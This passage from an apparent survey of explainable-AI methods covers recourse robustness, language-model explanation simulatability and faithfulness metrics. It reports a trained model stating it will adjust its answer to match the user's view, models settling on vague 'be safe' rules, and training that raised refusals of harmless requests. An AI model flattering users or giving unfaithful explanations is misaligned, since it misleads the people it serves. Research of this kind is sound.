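| DiCE with an autoencoder | 5% | 0.1% | 9% |

The comparison favours FastAR because it received the full list of rules, while the two DiCE searches were given only the fixed features and the autoencoder version wasn't given even those. The results nonetheless show that high validity is little evidence of feasibility. The genetic search reached 90% validity on incomes, yet more than three-quarters of its suggestions broke a rule. FastAR's perfect score means that it obeyed the rules it was given, which someone still has to write correctly.

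Even an allowed change may be useless as advice. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which countries had a high risk of death from COVID-19, then used ReLAX to suggest improvements for 16 of them. The suggestions included hiring more nurses, reducing obesity, lowering the death rate and reducing the share of people who live in cities. They cite real policies that match these suggestions, such as American visas for foreign nurses, as support for the method. However, the suggestion to lower the death rate only restates the goal. The counterfactuals also show only that the classifier would relabel a country with a smaller urban population, not that moving people out of cities would save lives.

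For some people, no feasible change would flip the decision. A failed search doesn't prove this, since the agent may have missed a change that works. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) describes a test that needs only query access to the model. The test samples records the person could reach and checks whether any gets a different prediction. If 300 independent samples all lead to refusal, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the reachable records, weighted by their probability of being sampled, would lead to approval. This result is more informative for the applicant than a counterfactual they can't act on, such as one that requires a different birthplace.

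### After the model changes

Paying down a debt can take a year, and by then the lender may have retrained its model. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained neural networks on four datasets, generated counterfactuals for them, and tested those counterfactuals on 200 altered versions of each network. Some had new training data or a different architecture, and others differed only in their random starting point. Counterfactuals from the standard gradient-based method, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017, stayed valid for only 52% to 68% of the altered networks on average.

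Retraining the networks on a resampled dataset changed only about 5% of predictions on ordinary test records. But a search for the smallest change tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the boundary is enough to reverse the result. The benchmark included no reinforcement-learning methods, but ReLAX and the class-aware agent probably have the same weakness, because they stop as soon as the prediction flips and lose reward for going further.

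Methods designed for robustness kept more counterfactuals valid, usually by requiring larger changes. On home-equity loan data, the most robust method, RobX, kept essentially all its counterfactuals valid, but even its milder setting required changes 2.2 times as large as the standard method's. Another method, APΔS, kept 95% valid with changes slightly smaller than the standard method's. But on breast cancer data, APΔS's counterfactuals survived 94% of small adjustments to the network's parameters and only 11% of retraining runs from a new starting point. Anyone claiming that a method is robust therefore needs to specify which kind of model change the claim covers.

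Advice can also stop working if enough people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company whose model screens software engineers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants learn that more activity would help, and some use tools that post automatic updates every day. By the time the company retrains its model, activity no longer indicates skill, so the new model doesn't use it.

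Suppose the model's scores in the loan table match real repayment rates, and refused applicants make themselves appear to have high incomes and low debt without becoming any more likely to repay. If only the 120 people with high incomes and high debt do this, the repayment rate among apparently ideal applicants falls from 90% to 82%, and a retrained model still approves them. If all the refused applicants do it, all 1,000 records look the same and the repayment rate is 57.4%. The retrained model then refuses everybody, including the 480 people the original model approved.

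König and colleagues prove that advice can fail in this way when it changes or depends on features that are effects, not causes, of being qualified. In their experiments, standard counterfactuals often became invalid, while a method that recommends only changes to causes stayed valid in a wide range of settings. That method requires knowing which features are causes, and an agent that sees only the model's outputs can't learn this, because it gets the same reward for a faked improvement as for a real one.

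Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object to making applicants bear the whole burden of model changes. They tested three robust recourse methods on 39 datasets and found that advice more likely to remain valid after model updates also tended to push people towards the profile of the majority. On most datasets with demographic information, it also widened the gap between groups in the effort needed for approval.

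They propose that the lender share the burden. Many different models usually predict about equally well, so when the lender updates its system, it can train several and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If one applicant's counterfactual has a probability p of surviving in a randomly chosen model, the probability that at least one of k models accepts it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5, three models raise this from 50% to 87.5%. The formula covers one applicant at a time, but the lender must choose one model for everybody, and a model that keeps the advice valid for one applicant may invalidate it for another. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most where about half the advice would otherwise have remained valid, but it didn't always keep all the advice valid. The commitment also binds only the lender that made it, so it doesn't protect an applicant who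 applies elsewhere.

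## Language models rewarded for explanations that predict behaviour

A counterfactual covers one changed record, so one query to the model is enough to check it, but an explanation in words can cover many records and has to be checked on several. Suppose a reader is told that the lender approved an applicant because "the model requires both a high income and low debt". The reader will correctly predict that the same applicant with high debt would be refused. A reader told only that "the applicant's income is high" will probably predict another approval, which is wrong.

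Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs after reading an explanation. The observer can be a person, but recent studies mostly use a second language model, called the simulator. This makes it practical to run the test thousands of times and use the score as a reward in training. In most of these studies, the model being explained is also a language model and writes its own explanations.

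### Measuring the gain

Simulators often guess correctly with no explanation at all. The simulatability gain is therefore the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

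The result is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make predictions worse. For Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small language model, simulators predicted 65.73% of answers correctly without explanations and 69.51% with them. The gain is 3.78 percentage points out of a possible 34.27, or 11%.

Mayne and colleagues made short descriptions of records from seven public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Each of 18 language models answered a yes-or-no question about a record and explained its answer. Five simulators then predicted the model's answer for a similar record. In most of the datasets, this second record was a real one that differed from the first in at most two features. Using real records avoids off-distribution inputs.

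Larger models mostly did better than Qwen 3 0.6B, but the gains did not keep rising with size. The fairly small Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalised gain, 36.5%, compared with 35.6% for Qwen 3 32B, 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The gain also depends on the simulator. The two strongest simulators improved by about 5 points and the other three by 11 to 12. The difference is smaller as a share of the possible improvement, but it remains, at about 23% for the strongest simulator and 34% for the weakest. Part of the gain came from correcting a bias towards predicting that the answer would change. Without explanations, the weakest simulator predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20%.

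To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave a higher normalised gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but explanations from other families provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

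Some explanations suggested the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Across the ten models with listed error rates, all five simulators were wrong on 6% to 15% of cases despite having the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though the count includes cases that the simulators would have got wrong anyway. The normalised gain averaged 42.8% on diabetes records but 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%).

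### Training on the simulator's success

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use the simulator's success as a training signal. The explanation here is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

One version of the method adds a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator succeed. Training then minimises

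−R · log p(faithful reasoning) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(unfaithful reasoning))

where p is the probability that the model gives to a piece of reasoning and the answer that follows it. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on 640 to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets covering logic, ethics and law. They scored the simulator by the geometric mean of how often it recognised that a cue had changed the answer and how often it avoided a false alarm. This score rose by 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, the simulator recognised 87% of the changed answers, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

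A simulator that saw only the answers did no better after training than before, so training had changed the reasoning. The training wasn't meant to stop the model from following cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model reasons that it was wrong, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers that it wasn't wrong.

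In a separate experiment with a Qwen model, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that opposed one.

The other version tests the reasoning on related questions written by a language model. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two datasets, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. On the other two datasets, accuracy improved because the answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning.

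This kind of training doesn't require a simulator. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question and reward the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it changed the answer, and for not mentioning it otherwise. Across a dataset, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. Training on one type of insertion carried over only weakly, if at all, to the other. Models trained only to predict which insertions had changed their answers learned to do so, but still rarely mentioned those insertions when explaining a decision.

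### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

A model can also become more predictable by changing its behaviour to fit its explanation. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, make this an explicit choice. Their method asks a model to describe how it handles some type of request and, separately, to respond to a request of that type. The reward measures how well the two agree, and a policy-gradient method minimises

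λ · (behaviour loss) + (1 − λ) · (explanation loss)

With λ = 0, training updates only the explanations. With λ = 1, it updates only the behaviour.

The first test used 100 imaginary coins with different biases. A model learned to generate flips for all 100 and to state the biases of 50. Self-CTRL then used 40 of the other coins, rewarding the model for stating biases that predicted its own flips. On the remaining ten coins, which Self-CTRL never used, the R-squared between stated and actual behaviour rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins scored 0.62.

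The second test concerned refusals. Llama 3.1 8B wrote rules for handling risky requests, and a jury of the same model, prompted with different ethical outlooks, judged whether Llama's responses followed the rules. Pres and colleagues evaluated the rules by measuring the normalised gain on 400 borderline requests and by having another model write requests that Llama should refuse according to a given rule.

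| What training updated | Normalised gain | Llama refused when its rule said it should |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |

Behaviour training improved safety the most, cutting the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, compared with 3.5% when training updated both. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10% and left the rules too vague to help the simulator.

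Vague rules are a persistent risk because they are easy to satisfy. In early runs, models often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. To counter this, Pres and colleagues prompted models to state what they would refuse, what they would provide and under which conditions. The training requests must also include some that the model refuses, because otherwise the refusal part of the rule is not tested.

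### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A simulator may solve the task itself and ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), using separate text classifiers that label, for example, the occupation in a biography or the emotion in a comment. The explanations were LIME's word scores, written rationales from a language model, or concepts extracted from the classifier's internals.

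The classifier had mislabelled half the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when they saw only the text, a description of the task and the names of the classes, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the mistakes without any information about the classifier.

Adding explanations made little difference for three of the four simulators and did not help the fourth. The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both scored 0.712, although one described the dentist class with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry" and the other gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence *against* it.

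One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the simulator can't answer from general knowledge. Poché and colleagues show that this rewards a different shortcut. A made-up explanation that only reveals which class each label stands for beat every real method they tested. Like a selector that encodes the answer, it scores well without explaining the classifier. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids one form of leakage by testing only explanations that list input features, because explanations in words can give away the predicted label.

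These results don't prove that the simulators didn't use the explanations, which may have contained little useful information. The simulators were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason before answering. Bypassing the explanation doesn't inflate the simulatability gain, which subtracts the accuracy the simulator reaches alone, but mainly makes a small gain hard to interpret. It is a bigger problem in training, because a reward for raw accuracy would also go to useless explanations whenever the simulator could answer correctly without them. Hase and Potts reduce this risk by choosing questions that the simulator tends to get wrong.

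### Which explanations help, and whom

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared feature attributions with rationales that the models wrote themselves. Three language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attributions came from a method that alters parts of the passage and records how the answer changes. A template turned the top-scoring part into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on…".

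| Explanation | Gain in exact matches, in points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A whole-sentence attribution was thus several times as useful as the model's own after-the-fact justification, while a single-word attribution was useless. Chain of thought helped most, but much of its benefit came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points, and still improved its predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average.

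Naming the right feature may not be enough to predict behaviour if the explanation omits what the feature does. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave a simulator three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None improved its predictions of which edits would matter. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. The researchers checked one tool's output for causal claims, and it almost never included a statement that one caused the other.

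People may benefit less than simulators do. In an earlier study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations improved a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. For 28 human participants predicting GPT-4's answers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct answers in 700, which could be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The simulator's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so a reward based on a simulator may select explanations that don't help people. (Feature attributions have their own user studies, covered later.)

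### Explaining a separate model

Neither Hase and Potts nor Pres and colleagues trained a language model to explain a separate predictive model. The method could be adapted to explain a lender's model. A language model would write an explanation, a simulator would use it to predict decisions on other applicants, and queries to the lender's model would show which predictions were right. The lender's model would have to stay fixed. If training could change it too, an explanation that wrongly attributed decisions to income alone might become true because the model had started to approve everyone with a high income.

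The explainer would have no privileged access to the lender's model, but the experiment with borrowed explanations suggests that this may matter little. However, those explanations came from language models that had reached the same answer and probably shared much of the same general knowledge. A model of several hundred decision trees may rely on patterns that no language model would guess, so the explainer would probably need to query the model before explaining it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote formulas for the stroke models.

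The choice of test applicants would matter as much as it does for a global surrogate. An explanation that cited only low debt would earn almost as much reward on past applicants as the true rule, so the lender would have to test explanations more often on applicants with low debt but without a high income.

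## Measuring faithfulness

Simulatability suits explanations in words, but trees, rules and feature attributions each have tests of their own, so their scores are hard to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures for any method that gives each input an explanation:

consistency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ received the same explanation as x)

sufficiency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x is also true of x′)

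Here f is the black box, x is the input being explained and x′ is another input drawn at random from a stated population. Averaging over x gives a score for the whole method.

Consistency and sufficiency differ for the selector that gave the age of the car as the reason for every refusal and for no other decision. Suppose some refused applicants receive the explanation "the car is eight years old". The lender refused everyone who received it, so its consistency is 100%. But the explanation is true of all applicants with eight-year-old cars, and the lender refuses only 38% of them, the same as for applicants in general, so its sufficiency is 38%.

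An anchor's sufficiency is its precision. For a surrogate tree, sufficiency equals consistency, because each path applies to exactly the people who receive it as their explanation. In the one-question loan tree, two random people from the low-debt leaf get the same decision 92.3% of the time, and two from the high-debt leaf always do, so consistency averages 96.2%. The tree's fidelity is higher, at 98%, because fidelity compares each person with the leaf's majority, while consistency compares pairs of people.

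SHAP has perfect consistency because its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed baseline, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. This is easy to achieve, since a method that assigned the whole difference to the first feature would also be perfectly consistent. Sufficiency is hard to define for SHAP and LIME because readers can't tell from a list of coefficients which other inputs the explanation covers. If every input gets a unique explanation, consistency can't be estimated from a sample.

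### Agreement near the input and far from it

Surrogates are easier to test because they make predictions of their own. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures their disagreement with the black box and then compares it with that of a simple reference:

D(g) = average of (g(x) − f(x))²

skill = 1 − D(g) / D(r)

Here g is the surrogate and r is the reference, such as a constant forecast. Skill is 1 if the surrogate matches the black box exactly, 0 if it does only as well as the reference, and negative if it does worse.

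LIME's equal-weight surrogate for the loan model misses every score by 0.075, so its D is 0.0056 for any group of applicants. Across all past applicants, a constant forecast of the average score, 0.574, has a D of 0.106, which gives the surrogate a skill of 0.95. Among applicants with high incomes, a constant forecast of their average, 0.82, has a D of 0.026, which lowers the surrogate's skill to 0.78. A skill score therefore means little unless the report names the reference forecast.

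Burger's first experiment used a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 locations where the network was almost exactly undecided, fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 random points around each one, and scored it on another 4,500. The baseline for comparison was the network's average output on the fitting points.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
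|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogates were least accurate at the point they were meant to explain, where their probabilities were off by 0.19 on average. This doesn't show in the overall figure because nearly four-fifths of the test points lay in the outer region. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because points on the decision boundary are a hard case and LIME's kernel would have given more weight to the nearby samples.

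A surrogate can also agree with the black box on inputs that can't exist. For the second experiment, Burger generated variations on 250 records from Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, using age, education, working hours, capital gains and capital losses. Adding independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to each feature made 72.9% of the variations impossible. With noise that preserved the correlations between features, the figure was 73.2%. Most of the impossible records had negative capital gains or losses. If someone has neither, Gaussian noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of samples. Resampling from the 150 most similar real people produced no impossible records.

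These figures don't apply to LIME in general. On six Adult features that excluded capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampler produced impossible records only 0.2% of the time. Preserving correlations reduces unusual combinations of values, which is a different problem from impossible records. In breast cancer data, where a tumour's radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated, independent noise produced unusual combinations of the two in 66.4% of samples, compared with 11.7% for correlated noise.

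The third experiment tested whether surrogates that agree equally well with the black box give the same explanation. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people, fitting LIME's regression to samples from six different samplers. Five of them reused real neighbours' records, and some of these shuffled columns to break the links between features. The surrogates fitted to these five samplers' data had nearly identical disagreement with the forest on real people nearby, at 0.0064 to 0.0066, yet shuffling changed the top-ranked feature for 16% to 20% of people. Good agreement therefore doesn't show which feature matters most. The sixth sampler, LIME's own, gave a disagreement of 0.0172 and a different top feature for 90% of people, but it differed from the others in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

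SHAP returns attribution scores rather than a function, so it has no predictions to compare with the model's. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) therefore builds a predictor from the relationship between each feature's values and its attributions. This step isn't part of SHAP, so a poor result may be due to the step rather than the attributions.

### Removing the features that rank highest

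The usual test for attributions removes features and records how the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two versions for images. The deletion test, which Agarwal and colleagues ran on RExL, removes pixels from most to least important, and a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

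For the loan applicant with both advantages, take "no" as the replacement value. Removing income first takes the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.2. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.425. Removing debt first gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and an area of 0.525, so the test favours an explanation that ranks income first. Other replacements give different areas:

| What replaces a removed feature | Area, income first | Area, debt first | Better ranking |
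|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed "no" | 0.425 | 0.525 | income first |
| A value from any past applicant | 0.699 | 0.719 | income first |
| A value from past applicants who match on the visible feature | 0.807 | 0.779 | debt first |

The winner depends on how the test fills in hidden features. Each of the three SHAP explanations calculated earlier for this applicant wins when the test uses the same method as the explanation. The test also uses only the order of the scores, so LIME's 0.45 and 0.25 get the same result as FEX's 0.95 and 0.75, although they divide the credit differently.

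Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with grey, but started insertion from a blurred image because inserting pixels into a plain canvas can create spurious evidence. If the first pixels inserted form an oval, for example, the classifier may label the image a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion tests the model near the original image, while insertion starts far from it. Sharply focused maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, so reporting only one of the two can favour a particular kind of explainer.

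Text researchers more often remove a whole selection at once. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, proposed two scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the selection)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the selection alone)

A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. Sufficiency here is measured on one altered input, unlike Dasgupta and colleagues' measure of the same name, which concerns other, unaltered inputs. With "no" as the replacement, selecting income gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4, and selecting debt gives 0.4 and 0.6. Selecting both gives 0.7 and 0, the best possible result, so a method can improve its scores by selecting more features.

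*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports the same flaw in newer versions of these scores, which keep each word at random with a probability equal to its attribution. A method with higher attributions keeps more words and can score better on sufficiency for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's attributions to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. With that control, their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

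### Retraining after removal

When removing part of an input makes a prediction collapse, either the model has lost information it needed or the altered input is unlike any it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much the second cause can matter by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. This reduced a trained network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

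Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove And Retrain). For each attribution method, ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are removed, the better the method scores. They checked the idea on artificial data in which four of 16 features were informative. They tried the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until the informative features started to be removed. On real photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking.

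But ROAR tests a new model, which may not use the same features as the one being explained. In the earlier lending example, all high-income applicants own homes and the model uses only home ownership. A correct explanation ranks home ownership first. When ROAR removes it, the new model uses income instead and accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct explanation appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that features can be redundant and test several levels of removal, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone. This can reveal the redundancy, but not which of those features the original model used.

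ROAR can also score an uninformative explanation above a faithful one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example in which the inputs are two independent coin tosses and the correct label is always the first toss. If a poor model relies on the second toss, a faithful explanation ranks that toss as most important. ROAR then removes it, and the retrained model predicts perfectly from the first toss. Another explanation always ranks the first toss as most important, whatever the model does, so it contains no information about the model. It still gets the better score, because removing the first toss leaves the retrained model guessing.

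To see whether this happens in practice, Song and colleagues smoothed attribution maps without using the model or the image, so the smoothing couldn't add information about either. One kind of smoothing improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, probably because smoothing makes the removed pixels form solid patches, which are harder to fill in than scattered pixels. Removing half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels left accuracy at 71.0%, while removing half as one random rectangle cut it to 28.2%.

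*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained network can also recognise the class from the shape of the removed area, which makes a good explanation look bad. This is a form of the encoding that EVAL-X was designed to detect. A variant of ROAR called ROAD fills the removed areas with noisy blends of the surrounding pixels, so that the network can't easily detect where they were. But ROAD doesn't fix the bias towards smooth maps. Smoothing improved its scores in 76 and 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

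### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid removing features by building data in which they know which features matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the label, so any attribution to it counts as an error. This scoring is reasonable if the classifier relies on the shapes alone, which the researchers have to assume.

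Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, does something similar for tabular data. Three artificial tasks each have 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. The effects are linear in one task, include sines and squares in another, and come mostly from products of two features in the third. Katakam compared attributions with the known answers, then ran ROAR on real data about incomes and credit card defaults. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies each feature's distance from its average by a gradient, after filtering out the gradient's directions that matter little across the training data.

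| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Products | ROAR, incomes | ROAR, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.401 | 0.379 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.376 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.394 | 0.383 |

The first three columns give the rank correlation with the known answer, so higher is better, while for ROAR lower is better. LIME was nearly the best method on the linear task and by far the worst on products, as one would expect of a linear surrogate. AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlation on all three artificial tasks but came last on the income data, where the differences were tiny. LIME narrowly beat it at picking out the most important features on the linear task, as did SHAP on the nonlinear task.

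The "known answer" may also differ from what the network learned, because Katakam derived it from the formula that generated the labels. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted their training data perfectly but were only about 85% accurate on new data, so they had probably memorised some noise. An explanation that gives weight to a noise feature may therefore describe the network correctly. Katakam left out misclassified records to reduce this problem. For the same two tasks, Katakam also defined the answer as the formula's gradient multiplied by the input, which is closer to AGOP-IxG than to SHAP or LIME.

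*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks for tables either give one importance score per feature for the whole dataset, which can't test explanations of single predictions, or suit only one kind of explainer. It proposes calculating each feature's importance by intervening on its value. This still requires choosing a definition of importance. Even for the loan model, whose workings are fully visible, different definitions give different correct attributions for the same applicant: 0.6 and 0.4, 0.45 and 0.25, or 0.135 and 0.191.

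### Comparing the tests and training for them

An explainer can score well on a faithfulness test because its calculation resembles the test's. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, on 32 datasets. One test, the faithfulness estimate, measures how well the attributions match the change in the prediction when features are altered. Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1 on this test, which Pereira and colleagues attribute to the test using much the same calculation. The three methods scored almost the same on a deletion test. For example, on records that all the models had classified correctly, one group of models scored 0.495 with LIME, 0.500 with KernelSHAP and 0.488 with feature ablation. LIME had the weakest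 faithfulness estimates, but it was run with only 200 samples and a narrow kernel, which may have lowered its scores.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train an explainer, Ra-NEM, directly on the insertion and deletion scores. At each training step, the network ranks an image's pixels. The program then draws a random number k, keeps the top k pixels, replaces the rest and measures the probability that the frozen classifier still gives to its original prediction. Since every k is equally likely, the average of these probabilities is the area under the insertion curve. Random noise added to the ranking, similar to the trick in L2X, lets gradients pass through it.

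The combined score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 across four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It ranked first on three of them and fifth on the other, where RISE ranked first. The score also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black and 0.261 with blur, though it scored higher than RISE and Integrated Gradients in both cases.

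As with FEX, a high score on a test that resembles the explainer's training may only reflect odd behaviour by the classifier on partly hidden images. Møller and colleagues reduced this risk by mixing three kinds of replacement in training. Among other tests, they randomised the classifier's weights and found that Ra-NEM's maps changed, so the maps depend on the classifier. They concede that a single ranking of pixels is best for every k only if the best k + 1 pixels always include the best k, which is unrealistic for many models.

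*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) instead trains the predictor so that its explanations get better insertion and deletion scores. This may be useful to a developer, but because it changes the model, it can't show that an explanation of the original model was faithful.

A real gain in a method's score may not come from the feature its designers emphasise. Several recent versions of Integrated Gradients use image generators to trace a curved path from a noise image to the photograph. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) changed one component at a time and found that the curves did not consistently help. A straight path from random noise instead of a black image, with no generator, matched or beat both generator-based versions they tested.

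Higher plausibility scores may not bring higher faithfulness scores. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier so that its heat maps would stay consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The hottest point then fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%. Results on three removal tests were mixed. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the third score stayed at 0.57. The study covered one dataset and one kind of heat map, and the changes in the removal scores were small compared with the variation between groups of patients. Even so, the improved overlap can't be taken as improved faithfulness, because earlier work on the same scans had shown that a model can identify the type of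 tumour from the rest of the image.

### What to report with a score

A report of a faithfulness score should give enough detail for others to repeat the test and see which claim the score supports. It should name the output tested, because a surrogate can match all of the model's approval decisions but give different probabilities. It should also describe the population of test inputs and how they differ from those used to fit the explanation. Burger recommends scoring a surrogate both across its neighbourhood and close to the explained input, and reporting impossible samples and changes in the explanation separately instead of combining all these measures into one number.

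To interpret a removal test, readers need to know the replacement value, the order and amount of removal, and whether the model was retrained. Sarpong and Commey recommend that analysts using SHAP on tree-based models report the version with independent replacement by default and discuss conditional replacement when features are structurally linked. Readers also need to know if an explainer was trained on the test's own score or fills in hidden features the same way the test does. Every score needs a reference for comparison, such as a random ranking or a constant forecast.

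Such a report on the one-question loan tree could be short. It would state that the tree matches 98% of the decisions on past applicants, while a rule that refuses everyone would match 52%. It would also name the one group the tree gets wrong and state that nobody has tested the tree at the new branch.

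## Why the same prediction can get different explanations

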